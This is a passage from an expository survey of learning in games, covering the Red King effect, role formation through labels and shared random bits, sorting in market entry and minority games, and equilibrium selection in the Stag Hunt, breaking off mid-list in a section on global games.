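In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) model encounters between members of two populations, each of whom either insists on the better role or accepts the worse one. If only one insists, that one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both accept, each gets *k*, where *k* is less than 2. Under the replicator dynamics, the equilibrium that favours the slower-evolving population has the larger basin of attraction when *k* is above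 1, and the smaller one when *k* is below 1.

This agrees with the result for gradient learners. In the mixed equilibrium, each side insists with probability (2 − *k*)/(3 − *k*), which is below one half exactly when *k* is above 1. The Chicken table is the case *k* = 5/3 with all incentives multiplied by 30.

*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) explains the advantage of learning slowly with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A driver in the game of Chicken can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since the other driver, who can still steer, will then swerve. A slow learner is committed in a similar way, but it has not chosen which action it is committed to. If it starts out cautious, it is stuck in the cautious role while the faster learner takes the risky one.

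*Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) compares learning algorithms whose average payoff eventually matches or beats what certain fixed changes to their play would have earned. In the Battle of the Sexes, the slower of two such learners became the follower and earned less, contrary to the common belief among researchers that the slower learner leads and the faster one adjusts. The formula above suggests why. In the mixed equilibrium of Aumann's version of the game, each player insists on their own favourite with probability 2/3, and speed should help when this probability is above one half. The match is only suggestive, since the two algorithms differed in more than speed.

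Other changes to the model can also reverse the advantage. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) finds that faster evolution may win when more than two individuals interact, even where slower evolution wins when only two interact. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, find that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also reverse it.

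Veller and colleagues studied finite populations in which rare mutations can move both sides from one equilibrium to the other. In games like Chicken, a shorter generation time hurt a population at first but made no difference in the long run. Stronger natural selection, which also speeds up adaptation, hurt it at first but helped it in the long run. So "the slower side wins" describes where agents first settle, but may not describe where they spend most of their time if disturbances keep moving them between equilibria.

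### Bargaining between social groups

Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* applies the Red King effect to social groups. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a population whose members meet at random. Then 80% of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, but only 20% of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. A minority member therefore gets four times as much experience of the other group and adapts to it faster, although members of both groups learn in the same way. The ratio stays at four to one even if everyone avoids the other group to some extent.

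O’Connor tested the idea in simulations where individuals from two groups pair up to divide a resource of 10 units. Each demands a low amount *L*, an even share of 5, or a high amount 10 − *L*. If the two demands total no more than 10, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing. Everyone remembers the last few demands they met from each group and chooses the demand that would have earned the most against them. The runs ended either with both groups demanding 5 of each other, or with one group always demanding the high amount and the other accepting the low one.

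When *L* was 3, 4 or 4.5, a larger majority was more likely to get the high share. When *L* was 1 or 2, the minority had the advantage, but the effect was weaker because the even split was by far the most common result.

At the start, the demands are roughly random. A low demand then earns *L* for certain, while a high demand succeeds a third of the time and earns (10 − *L*)/3 on average. When *L* is 4.5, the low demand earns more (4.5 against 1.8), but when *L* is 2, the high demand does (2.7 against 2). The minority adapts first, so it moves towards whichever demand earns more early on, and the majority then adjusts. Drivers who start above or below 1/4 in Chicken face the same situation.

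O'Connor also found that risk aversion turned the minority's advantage at *L* = 2 into a disadvantage, because it made the certain low payoff more attractive. Mutual suspicion also favored the majority. In one set of runs with a 90% majority and *L* = 3, the majority's chance of ending up with the high share rose from 20% to about 85% as people became more likely to open with a high demand when they first met the other group.

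These simulations of very simple people show that group size alone could produce an unequal convention, but not that it has in any actual society. They do isolate the cause fairly well. O'Connor notes that the effect disappears under a learning rule that makes both groups revise their behaviour at the same rate.

### Labels that change no payoff

In these models, group membership makes one side learn faster and lets people act differently depending on whom they meet. The second effect is enough to create roles even when everyone learns at the same speed.

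In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker argued that evolution will usually lead animals to settle contests over a resource without a fight, by using a visible difference between them as a cue. Two animals that meet over a resource usually differ in some such way. For example, one may have discovered the resource before the other came. The difference can settle the contest even if it has no effect on what the resource is worth to them or on who would win a fight.

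In Chicken, the corresponding rule is to go straight if you arrived first and swerve if you arrived second. Suppose each driver is first half the time. Against an opponent who follows the rule, a driver's average payoffs are:

- following the rule: 20
- always swerving: 15
- always going straight: 5
- following the opposite rule: 0

The rule is a strict equilibrium because anyone who deviates from it earns less. It can also take over a population that plays the mixed equilibrium. Rule-followers and mixers both earn 22.5 against a mixer, but against a rule-follower, another rule-follower earns 20 and a mixer earns 12.5. As the rule spreads, the average payoff falls from 22.5 to 20, which is also the average under the traffic light that always showed one green and one red.

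The opposite rule, under which the first to arrive gives way, is just as stable. Arrival order therefore lets drivers take different roles but doesn't determine who takes which. A small majority following either rule is enough to settle this, because each rule works better as more drivers follow it.

Maynard Smith and Parker added that animals will still fight if they are unsure which of them holds which position. Suppose each driver independently mistakes the order of arrival with probability *e*. A driver who believes it was first meets an opponent who also goes straight with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Going straight is worthwhile only if that probability is at most 1/4, so the rule fails once *e* exceeds about 15%.

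A permanent label can give an agent a lasting role, unlike order of arrival, which changes each time drivers meet. In reinforcement learning, designers often train a single neural network to control all the agents and add an ID to each agent's input so that the network can tell them apart. The network can then learn one behaviour for agent 1 and another for agent 2.

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) compared agents with and without IDs. The agents shared one network and moved around a square grid towards a single goal. Each received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.005 for every step. A test counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal. With IDs, the agents succeeded often on small, sparsely occupied grids and hardly ever on large or crowded ones, with an unstable region in between. Without IDs,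 the success rate stayed flat at all densities and the region of reliable coordination disappeared.

This is evidence that IDs helped the agents coordinate, but only weak evidence about roles. Yamaguchi measured success and the stability of training, and did not check whether particular agents took up particular behaviours. The runs without IDs covered only the two smaller grid sizes, with 25 repetitions each instead of 50. Even without IDs, the agents stood on different squares, so they had other information that could set them apart.

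An outside coordinator could assign labels to the agents while they run. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this in systems that one operator already monitors, such as warehouse robots. Roles that suited the team during training may no longer suit it when conditions change, and the agents may not be able to rearrange themselves because each observes only part of the situation.

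### One policy for every agent

Without IDs, agents that run the same policy on identical observations have identical action probabilities. This is a problem in the XOR game, where two agents earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If each agent chooses the first action with probability *p*, their actions differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A policy that never randomises scores 0. The best shared policy, *p* = 1/2, succeeds half the time, and more training can't improve on that.

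Larger groups do worse. Suppose *n* agents each choose one of *n* equally good targets, and the team wants one agent at each. The best that a shared policy can do is to choose uniformly at random. Any given agent then collides with at least one other with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1).

If each agent picks at random from as many targets as there are agents, the chance that it picks the same target as another agent is 50% for two agents, 56% for three and 61% for ten. For large teams, the chance approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. The team's loss depends on what happens when agents collide. If they all get nothing, a large team loses about 63% of what it could have earned. If one of them still collects the target, the team loses only the targets that nobody chose, about 37% (1/*e*) of the total. Agents that share a preference for one target,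 as copies of a language model may, lose more in both cases.

### Exchanging random bits

Agents with the same policy can still coordinate if they see each other's random draws. Let two agents in the XOR game each draw *k* random bits and exchange them. If the two strings differ, the agent with the lower one takes the first action and the other takes the second. The strings are the same with probability 2^(−*k*), and in that case both agents choose at random and succeed half the time. The overall chance of success is therefore

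1 − 2^(−*k*) + ½ × 2^(−*k*) = 1 − 2^(−(*k* + 1)).

With no bits this is 50%, with one bit 75%, with three bits 94% and with ten bits 99.95%.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) proves a version of this for any number of agents. Its formula gives 1 − 2^(−*k*) for two agents because it counts a tie as a failure. Larger groups need longer strings to avoid ties. With eight agents, ten-bit strings have a 97% chance of all being different. The paper traces the need for randomness to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break symmetry deterministically.

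They then built the idea into a neural network. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and shows it to the team. Each agent considers only teammates with higher numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore bases its action only on the task, and the others can adjust to it.

In XOR games with two and three agents, this method succeeded every time. Six standard methods always failed when the agents took the action their policy rated highest. When the agents sampled actions from the policy, these methods succeeded at the rate expected from chance, 50% with two agents and 22% with three. Patil and colleagues also tried replacing the shared numbers with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. That did no better than chance, because an agent can't coordinate with another agent's noise if it doesn't see that noise. One existing method also succeeded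 every time. Its agents act in a fixed order and each takes account of the earlier choices, so the order serves as a label.

The method has limits even in this simple game. A policy trained with two agents and three actions failed completely when a third agent joined. With five agents, training did not work at all. Five agents acting at random all choose different actions less than 4% of the time, so they rarely receive a reward to learn from.

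Agents don't need shared random numbers when they can already be distinguished by their surroundings. In a task where agents gather food that reappears at random places, Patil and colleagues found that the method worked about as well without the random ranking. In a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, the ranking lowered the win rate in the training scenario from 100% to 83%. But in a larger battle they had not trained on, the agents won 50% of the time with the ranking and never without it. Patil and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ranking's structure. The XOR result is clearer evidence for tie-breaking, because soldiers in a battle already differ in position and type, so the ranking may have helped them for some other reason.

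The agents in these experiments all share one reward, so none has a reason to cheat. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who could choose its number would always announce the winning one, so the draw has to be something neither driver controls, such as a coin toss that both can watch. Patil and colleagues' agents also draw new numbers at every step, so an agent that leads at one step may follow at the next, and the agents would have to remember the result of a draw for their roles to last.

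### Keeping the first roles that work

Agents that meet repeatedly can use their own past actions, instead of an exchange of random numbers, to settle into different roles. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller worked out how in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990). Their players want the same outcomes but have no shared names for the actions or the players, so they cannot agree in advance on who does what. They must act at random until they happen to coordinate, then treat that success as a precedent.

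In the XOR game, each agent chooses at random until the two differ, and from then on repeats its last action. They differ with probability one half in each round, so this takes two rounds on average, including one failure. The chance that they have differed by round *k* + 1 is 1 − 2^(−(*k* + 1)), which equals the chance of success after exchanging *k* bits. Each failed round therefore has the same effect as exchanging one bit, except that the agents lose a payoff.

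Both agents can follow this procedure with the same policy. They begin with identical observations, but after the first success each remembers having taken a different action. Under the shared policy, each keeps repeating its own action, so the random choices from that round become lasting roles.

The procedure is much more expensive when the agents want the same role. Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly, and whoever goes straight in the first round where they differ keeps that role for good. Let each round count for 90% as much as the one before, and express all payoffs as weighted averages per round. If *V* is the value of still being undecided and *p* the probability that the other driver goes straight, the payoffs are:

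- swerving: (1 − *p*)(3 + 0.9*V*)
- going straight: 40(1 − *p*) + *p*(−3 + 0.9*V*)

In the symmetric equilibrium both equal *V*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.93 and *V* ≈ 0.23. The drivers crash in 86% of the rounds before they settle, which takes between seven and eight rounds on average. They would average 22.5 if they ignored the past and played the one-round mixture every time, and 20 if they tossed a coin for the roles. Because the precedent lasts forever, each driver has a reason to hold out for the better role, but holding out uses up almost all of the roles' value.

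### When agents stop sharing a policy

A team that trains one shared policy may later let each agent's copy learn separately. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies whether the shared policy would then persist. It considers games where all agents receive the same payoff, and shared policies that are locally optimal, meaning no small change made by all the agents together would improve the result.

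They proved that every such policy is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose one agent could gain by switching to another strategy. Then all *n* agents could shift a small amount of probability towards that strategy. For a small enough shift, the team would gain about *n* times as much as if one agent made the shift alone, so the shared policy could not have been locally optimal.

An equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing its policy alone. In the XOR game, if the agents choose the first action with probabilities *x* and *y*, the team's expected payoff is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. At the best shared policy, both probabilities are 1/2 and the payoff is 1/2. If only one agent changes its probability, the payoff stays at 1/2. But if one agent raises its probability by *d* and the other lowers its probability by *d*, the payoff becomes 1/2 + 2*d*². A shift of 0.1 raises the payoff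 to 0.52, and a shift of 0.5 raises it to 1.

Emmons and colleagues found the same instability in broad classes of games where the best shared policy randomises. As long as the agents must share a policy, training keeps them at that randomised policy. Once each agent can learn its own policy, gradient learning amplifies any small difference between them, as it does for the two drivers in Chicken, and the agents separate into roles. In these games the separation benefits all the agents, because they share the payoff.

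The theorem depends on that shared payoff. If both drivers in Chicken had to go straight with the same probability *p*, each would average 30 − 20*p* − 40*p*². The best shared policy would therefore be to always swerve, which is not an equilibrium. If two drivers trained as a team and then began to learn for themselves, both would start moving towards going straight. If they started with the same policy, a faster learner would reach that action first.

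## Sorting in large groups

When more than two agents split into roles, the right number must end up in each role. Economists study this problem with the market entry game. Each of *N* agents decides whether to enter a market or stay out, without knowing what the others will choose. Staying out pays a fixed amount *v*. Entering pays *v* + *r*(*c* − *m*), where *m* is the number of entrants, *c* is the market's capacity, and *r* is how much each extra entrant lowers every entrant's payoff. The market can also represent a road or a bar that gets less pleasant as it fills up.

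Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, ran an experiment with six players, *v* = 8, *r* = 2 and *c* = 2.1. Anyone who stays out gets $8.00, and the entrants get:

| Number who enter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to each entrant** | $10.20 | $8.20 | $6.20 | $4.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 |

If exactly two agents enter, either would drop from $8.20 to $8.00 by leaving, and any of the other four would drop from $8.00 to $6.20 by joining them. Nobody is indifferent, so this is a strict equilibrium. With fewer than two entrants someone gains by joining, and with more than two someone gains by leaving. The pure equilibria are therefore the 15 ways of choosing two entrants from six agents. (If the capacity were exactly 2, the second entrant would get $8.00 either way and would be indifferent.)

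There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium. An agent's own entry adds one to *m*, so the agent is indifferent between entering and staying out when it expects *c* − 1 = 1.1 of the others to enter. If each of the other five enters with probability *y*, this requires 5*y* = 1.1, or *y* = 0.22. On average 1.32 agents enter, and each agent expects $8.00. In other equilibria, some agents randomise while the rest have fixed roles. For example, two agents may always stay out while the other four each enter with probability 0.367.

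### How learning separates the agents

Duffy and Hopkins analysed two learning rules. In one, reinforcement learning, each agent keeps a score for entering and a score for staying out. After every round, it adds its payoff to the score of the action it took. Its probability of entering in the next round is the entry score divided by the sum of the two scores.

In stochastic fictitious play, the agent also updates the score of the action it did not take, adding the payoff that action would have earned. To do this, it must know the payoff rule and how many agents entered. It then usually picks the action with the higher score but sometimes picks the other, which makes its choice a noisy best reply to how the others have played so far.

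Under both rules, an agent tends to enter more often when entering pays more on average than staying out. Let *T* be the sum of all the agents' probabilities of entering, and *yᵢ* the probability for agent *i*. Agent *i* expects *T* − *yᵢ* competitors, so its average gain from entering is

*r*(*c* − 1 − *T* + *yᵢ*).

The last term makes the agents' entry probabilities diverge. Suppose agent A enters with probability 0.32, agent B with probability 0.12, and the other four with probability 0.22. The expected number of entrants is still 1.32. But A expects only 1.00 competitors and gains $0.20 on average by entering, while B expects 1.20 and loses $0.20. A therefore enters more often and B less often, which widens the difference between their incentives. The other four expect 1.10 competitors and have no reason to change yet.

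This works for any pair of agents. Whichever of the two enters more often faces less competition, because it does not compete with itself. The difference between their gains from entering is *r* times the difference between their probabilities of entering, whatever the rest of the group does.

To prove that the agents must end up in fixed roles, Duffy and Hopkins first had to rule out endless cycling. They used the quantity

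*V* = *r* Σ *yᵢ*(*c* − 1 − ½ Σ *yⱼ*),

where the inner sum runs over all agents other than *i*. If one agent changes its strategy, *V* changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected payoff. In the six-agent game, *V* is 2.4 when two agents always enter and the rest never do, 2.2 with one such entrant, and 0.6 with three. At the symmetric mixture it is about 1.45. Reinforcement learning raises *V* on average until the agents reach a resting point. A slightly modified version of *V* does the same for fictitious play.

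They then showed that every mixed equilibrium is a saddle, as in two-player Chicken. At the symmetric mixture, the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink add up to zero but can't all be zero, so some deviations must grow. The agents' random choices always produce such deviations, so the agents cannot stay at the mixture.

The resulting theorem covers any number of agents if the capacity is not a whole number. Reinforcement learners converge with probability one to a pure equilibrium, in which some agents always enter and the rest never do. Duffy and Hopkins call this sorting. Agents using stochastic fictitious play converge to a point near a pure equilibrium if their choices are not too noisy. At a noise level Duffy and Hopkins consider typical, the two regular entrants would each enter about 89% of the time.

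### Why sorting can be slow

The theorem does not limit how long sorting can take, and the incentives in this game are weak. Once the agents have sorted, an entrant earns only $0.20 more than it would by staying out. At the symmetric mixture, entering and staying out pay the same.

Agent A gains an average of $0.20 from entering. After 50 rounds at about $8 each, its two scores add up to about 400, not counting their starting values. Its probability of entering then rises by an average of 0.32 × 0.68 × 0.20/400, or about 0.0001 per round. Early rounds change this probability much more because the scores are still small, so early luck can strongly influence which agents become entrants.

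The entrant's advantage is especially small here because Duffy and Hopkins chose a capacity just above a whole number to keep the game similar to earlier experiments. With a capacity of 2.5, an entrant who left or an outsider who joined would lose $1.00.

### The experiment

Duffy and Hopkins recruited 54 undergraduates and divided them into nine groups of six. Each group played 100 rounds of the game, and three groups were assigned to each of three conditions:

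- In the limited-information condition, subjects saw only their own payoffs and did not know they were playing with other people.
- In the aggregate-information condition, they also knew the payoff rule and saw how many people had entered.
- In the full-information condition, they also saw what each of the other five had chosen, listed by ID number.

The results below are for the last ten rounds. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly entries are divided among the six people. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if two people make all the entries.

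| | Limited | Aggregate | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups fully sorted | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average entrants in each group | 1.1, 1.9, 2.3 | 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

One full-information group settled into fixed roles in round 54 and another in round 85, and both kept them until the end. The third stayed sorted for only seven rounds. By the end, one of its members always entered and three always stayed out, but the other two were still switching.

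The limited-information groups moved towards sorting late in the session, with three or four people in each staying out at least 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. This is roughly what reinforcement learning predicts. But knowing the payoff rule and the number of entrants did not help groups sort, and over the whole session the aggregate-information groups earned less than the others. All nine groups averaged less than the $8.00 a round that anyone could have guaranteed by always staying out.

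Neither learning rule explains why seeing individual choices would help, because payoffs depend only on how many people enter. People who enter repeatedly may be able to convince the others that their places are taken. In the group that sorted first, three people competed for the two places until one gave up. Their average payoff fell to $6.20 over one ten-round stretch. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case and considered the evidence for this explanation weak. The comparison between conditions is also uncertain, since each had only three groups.

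### The total settles before the roles do

The number of entrants can reach its equilibrium range long before the agents settle into roles. Under the replicator dynamics, a gap between two agents' entry probabilities near the symmetric mixture grows at the rate *ry*(1 − *y*), while an error in the total shrinks *N* − 1 times as fast. The two rates are equal with two agents, as in Chicken, but with six they are 0.34 and 1.72. If everyone enters slightly too often, each agent faces extra competition from all the others and so has a reason to cut back. The difference in the competition two agents face depends only on their own two entry probabilities, however large the group is.

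Perepelitsa (2015), in *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting in market*, estimated both times for large groups whose scores change only slightly in each round. Let *M* be the number of rounds per unit of time, and let *h* play the part of *r*. The estimates, leaving out constant factors, are:

- time for the total to approach capacity: 1/(*MNh*)
- time for the agents to sort: 1/(*MNh*²)

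Sorting therefore takes about 1/*h* times as long as it takes the total to settle. With 1,000 agents and *h* = 0.0001, the total would settle in roughly 10 rounds and the roles in roughly 100,000.

In this calculation, luck determines which role each agent settles into. Some happen to enter in crowded rounds and others in uncrowded ones, so their scores gradually spread out. An agent whose score has moved far enough in either direction takes the same action almost every time.

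The sorting estimate is heuristic, and it leaves out the difference in competition that separated A from B. In the example with 1,000 agents, that difference alone would separate them in roughly 10,000 rounds. This is faster than chance alone would separate them, but still about 1,000 times longer than the total takes to settle. The conclusion that the total settles first therefore seems more reliable than the exact formula for the sorting time.

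*On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) replaces the individual agents with a continuous distribution of scores and derives an equation for how that distribution changes. It proves that the share of agents with scores in any fixed range goes to zero over time, so the agents sort. It also proves that average entry approaches the equilibrium range, but only under stricter conditions, including that every agent always keeps some minimum probability of entering.

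Bou Dagher and colleagues' equation also implies that the total adjusts faster than the roles, though they inferred the two time scales from it informally. Their proofs apply to the equation, not directly to a finite group of agents. To derive the equation, they assumed that different agents' scores are statistically independent. This assumption is plausible in a large group, but they did not prove it, and it again removes the small difference in competition between agents.

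An observer has to follow each agent's choices over time to tell whether roles have formed, because the total number of entrants can be stable without them. If 1,000 agents each enter independently with probability 0.3, about 300 enter in a typical round, with a standard deviation of about 14. The total would look fairly steady even though every agent was choosing at random. Individual choices can change even when the total is constant. In the full-information group that failed to stay sorted, exactly two people entered in every round from 61 to 70, but twice during those rounds an entrant and an outsider swapped places.

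### El Farol and the minority game

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem, named after the El Farol bar. People decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded, and they use past attendance to predict how many others will go. If everyone predicts an empty bar, everyone goes and the prediction is wrong. Researchers have since put language-model agents in the same situation.

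Physicists simplified the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players choose between two options, and those on the less popular side win. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) compares research on this game with the economics of learning.

Whether the sorting results carry over to the El Farol bar problem depends on the payoffs and the learning rule. Bou Dagher and colleagues treat El Farol as a market entry game. If the payoffs are those of the entry game and the bar's capacity isn't a whole number, Duffy and Hopkins's theorem applies to bar-goers who use either of the theorem's two learning rules. It does not cover Arthur's version, in which people choose among ways of predicting attendance.

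The theorem does not cover the minority game either, because the game's pure equilibria are not strict. With five players, two win and three lose. A loser who switched sides would make the winning side the majority and still lose, so the losers are indifferent between staying and switching. Kets reports a weaker result for the replicator dynamics with a separate population for each player position. The set of equilibria in which at most one player randomises is stable, and all other resting points are unstable. Learning can therefore lead all players but one to fixed roles while the remaining player keeps randomising.

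There is less theory for route-choice games, where drivers choose between roads that slow down as more people use them. Kets notes that beliefs under fictitious play converge to an equilibrium. The similarity between the games suggests that other learning rules may behave as they do in market entry games, but this is a conjecture.

The learning model that physicists usually use for the minority game does not produce sorting. Each player has a few randomly chosen rules that map recent winning sides to an action, and tends to use the rule with the best record. Players also score the rules they did not use, but ignore that switching would have changed the total. In the six-person entry game, an outsider who made this mistake would see two entrants earning $8.20 each and conclude that entering would have paid $0.20 more, but a third entrant would have earned $6.20.

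This mistake removes the *yᵢ* term that drives agents apart. In the minority game, the numbers on the two sides keep fluctuating. If the group is large and the players' rules use only a few past rounds, players crowd onto the same side and do much worse than if they chose at random. With a somewhat longer memory, they do better than random but don't reach a pure equilibrium. When researchers changed the model so that players accounted for their own effect on the total, play converged to a pure equilibrium.

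In laboratory experiments, people often behave more like the players in the physicists' model than standard learning theories predict. In the market entry, route-choice and minority game experiments that Kets reviews, average behaviour quickly comes close to equilibrium while individuals keep switching between options. In one route-choice experiment, some people changed roads after meeting congestion, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to change. These opposite reactions partly cancelled out, so the average number of drivers on each road stayed near equilibrium even though the drivers had not settled on particular roads.

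## How a group settles on one shared convention

In the Stag Hunt, the hunters only need to choose the same animal, and both prefer stag. But a hunter does better with hare whenever it believes the chance that its partner hunts stag is below 2/3, so hare is the better choice for two thirds of the possible starting beliefs. Two gradient learners are slightly more likely to end up hunting hare. They do so whenever their starting probabilities of hunting stag add up to less than 4/3, which is true of 7/9 of all starting pairs.

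A group's starting point may not permanently determine its convention. Agents make mistakes and experiment, and if enough of them deviate at once, the group can switch to the other convention. Economists call the problem of which convention prevails equilibrium selection.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) set out two standards for comparing equilibria. One is payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt, this is the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag.

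Risk dominance compares how much a player loses by deviating alone from each convention. A hunter who abandons the stag convention gets 3 instead of 4, losing 1, while a hunter who abandons the hare convention gets 0 instead of 2, losing 2. In a symmetric game with two actions, the equilibrium with the larger loss is risk-dominant, so hare is risk-dominant here. This always agrees with the earlier test of which action earns more against a partner equally likely to choose either.

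If the players have different payoffs, the comparison uses the product of their losses. In Aumann's Battle of the Sexes, the losses at each event are 2 and 1, so both products are 2 and neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when it conflicted with risk dominance, so their theory selects the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag. In most later learning models, players settle on hare instead.

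Harsanyi and Selten also used a "tracing procedure", which starts from a prior guess about everyone's play and follows a path of equilibria as the players gradually replace that guess with each other's actual strategies. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study a related path for games in which players get nothing if their choices don't match. Players begin by choosing uniformly at random, then put increasing weight on payoffs. With two players, the path leads to the outcome with the largest sum of square roots of the payoffs, provided no other outcome ties with it. For example, if one outcome gives the players 9 and 1 and another gives them 3.5 each, the sums are 4 and about 3.7, so this procedure selects the first. Risk dominance selects the second, because the product of its payoffs is larger (12.25 against 9). Two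 sensible procedures can therefore select different outcomes even in very simple games, although the theorem doesn't cover the Stag Hunt, where a player who hunts hare alone still gets a positive payoff.

### Selection by rare mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked which convention is harder to leave by accident. Suppose 12 hunters each play a best reply to the group's mix of actions in the previous round, except that each independently does the opposite with a small probability *ε*.

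If everyone hunts hare, a single hunter who hunts stag by mistake returns to hare in the next round. Stag becomes worthwhile only once two thirds of the group hunt it, so about 8 hunters have to make that mistake at once. If everyone hunts stag, hare becomes worthwhile once the share hunting stag falls to two thirds, which takes only about 4 simultaneous mistakes.

The chance that 8 particular hunters err together is *ε*⁸, and for 4 particular hunters it is *ε*⁴. There are 495 ways to choose 8 hunters out of 12, and also 495 ways to choose 4, so when mistakes are rare the group is roughly 1/*ε*⁴ times more likely to leave stag in a given round than to leave hare. The table shows the calculation, counting a tie as having left.

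| Mistake rate | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare | Share of time on stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 rounds | 290,000 rounds | 0.013% |
| 5% | 450 rounds | 62 million rounds | 0.0007% |
| 1% | 215,000 rounds | 21 trillion rounds | 0.000001% |

As mistakes become rarer, the group stays longer in both conventions, but the time it takes to leave hare grows much faster. In the limit, the group spends all its time on hare. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the long-run time stays above zero as the mistake rate goes to zero, so hare is the only stochastically stable state here. The same calculation gives the risk-dominant equilibrium in any symmetric coordination game with two actions, as long as the group is large enough that rounding doesn't matter.

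Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same conclusion for two-action coordination games with a different model, in which players respond to a sample of recent plays and occasionally make mistakes. He also gave a method for games with more than two conventions. For each pair of conventions, he counts the fewest mistakes needed to move from one to the other. Then, for each convention, he finds the set of these moves that leads there from all the others with the fewest total mistakes. The convention with the lowest total is the stochastically stable one, and it need not be the one that wins every pairwise comparison.

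### Long waits and near neighbours

The main objection to this theory is the length of the waits in the table. At a 1% mistake rate, a group of 12 that started on stag would stay there for about 215,000 rounds. A group of 120 would need about 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave stag, which would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ rounds. The long-run prediction would be irrelevant over any period that matters, because the starting point would decide the convention.

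Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the wait can be far shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 12 hunters are in a ring and each responds only to the hunters on its left and right. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare faces stag with probability 1/2. This is below the 2/3 needed for stag to be the better choice, so it hunts hare. If two adjacent hunters both switch to hare by mistake, they keep each other there, and the hunters on either side of them switch too. Hare spreads by two hunters a round and takes over the ring in five rounds.

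At a 1% mistake rate, two adjacent hunters somewhere in the ring err together about once in 800 rounds, whereas the simultaneous mistakes needed in the fully mixed group occur about once in 215,000 rounds. A larger ring has more adjacent pairs, so the first joint mistake comes sooner.

The same argument does not work for stag. In a ring of hare hunters, the hunter at each end of a short run of stag hunters has one neighbour of each kind and goes back to hare, so the run shrinks from both ends. Local interaction therefore resolves the objection about waiting times only for groups moving towards the risk-dominant convention.

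### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that counting mistakes works only if every mistake is about equally likely. If the mistake rate may depend on what the group is currently doing, any strict equilibrium can be the one that survives, given suitable rates.

Suppose hunters err with probability *ε* when hare is the best reply but only *ε*³ when stag is, perhaps because well-fed hunters experiment less. Leaving stag still takes 4 mistakes, but their joint probability is of order *ε*¹². Leaving hare takes 8 mistakes, with a joint probability of order *ε*⁸. As *ε* shrinks, the group spends nearly all its time on stag.

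One reply is to derive the mistake rates from an account of why agents err. Under logit choice, for example, an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, analyse this rule alongside the one with equal mistake rates. Under logit choice, the difficulty of leaving a convention is the total payoff that erring agents give up along the way. For 12 hunters with the Stag Hunt payoffs, their formula gives 9 for leaving hare and 2.5 for leaving stag. Hare is still the convention that survives, by a wider margin than the 8 to 4 under equal mistake rates.

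It is plausible that agents make mistakes less often when the losses would be larger, but also that they experiment less when they are satisfied, and these two assumptions favor different conventions. Bergin and Lipman's result therefore means that the prediction of hare depends on how the agents in question make mistakes. That is an empirical question for people and animals and a design choice for artificial agents.

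### Slightly noisy signals about the payoffs

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) arrived at risk dominance without relying on players' mistakes or repeated play. In their model, each player receives only a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the payoffs.

Suppose the value of a hare varies, so that hunting hare yields a payoff of 3 + *θ* if the other hunts stag and 2 + *θ* if both hunt hare. The usual payoff table has *θ* = 0. Stag is better when the chance *q* that the partner hunts stag exceeds (2 + *θ*)/3. Whatever the partner does, hare is better if *θ* is above 1 and stag is better if *θ* is below −2. Between these values, both conventions are equilibria for hunters who know *θ*.

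Now suppose each hunter sees *θ* plus a private error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Before seeing this signal, neither hunter has any reason to think some values of *θ* are more likely than others.

1. A hunter whose signal is above 1 expects *θ* to be above 1 and hunts hare whatever it thinks its partner will do.
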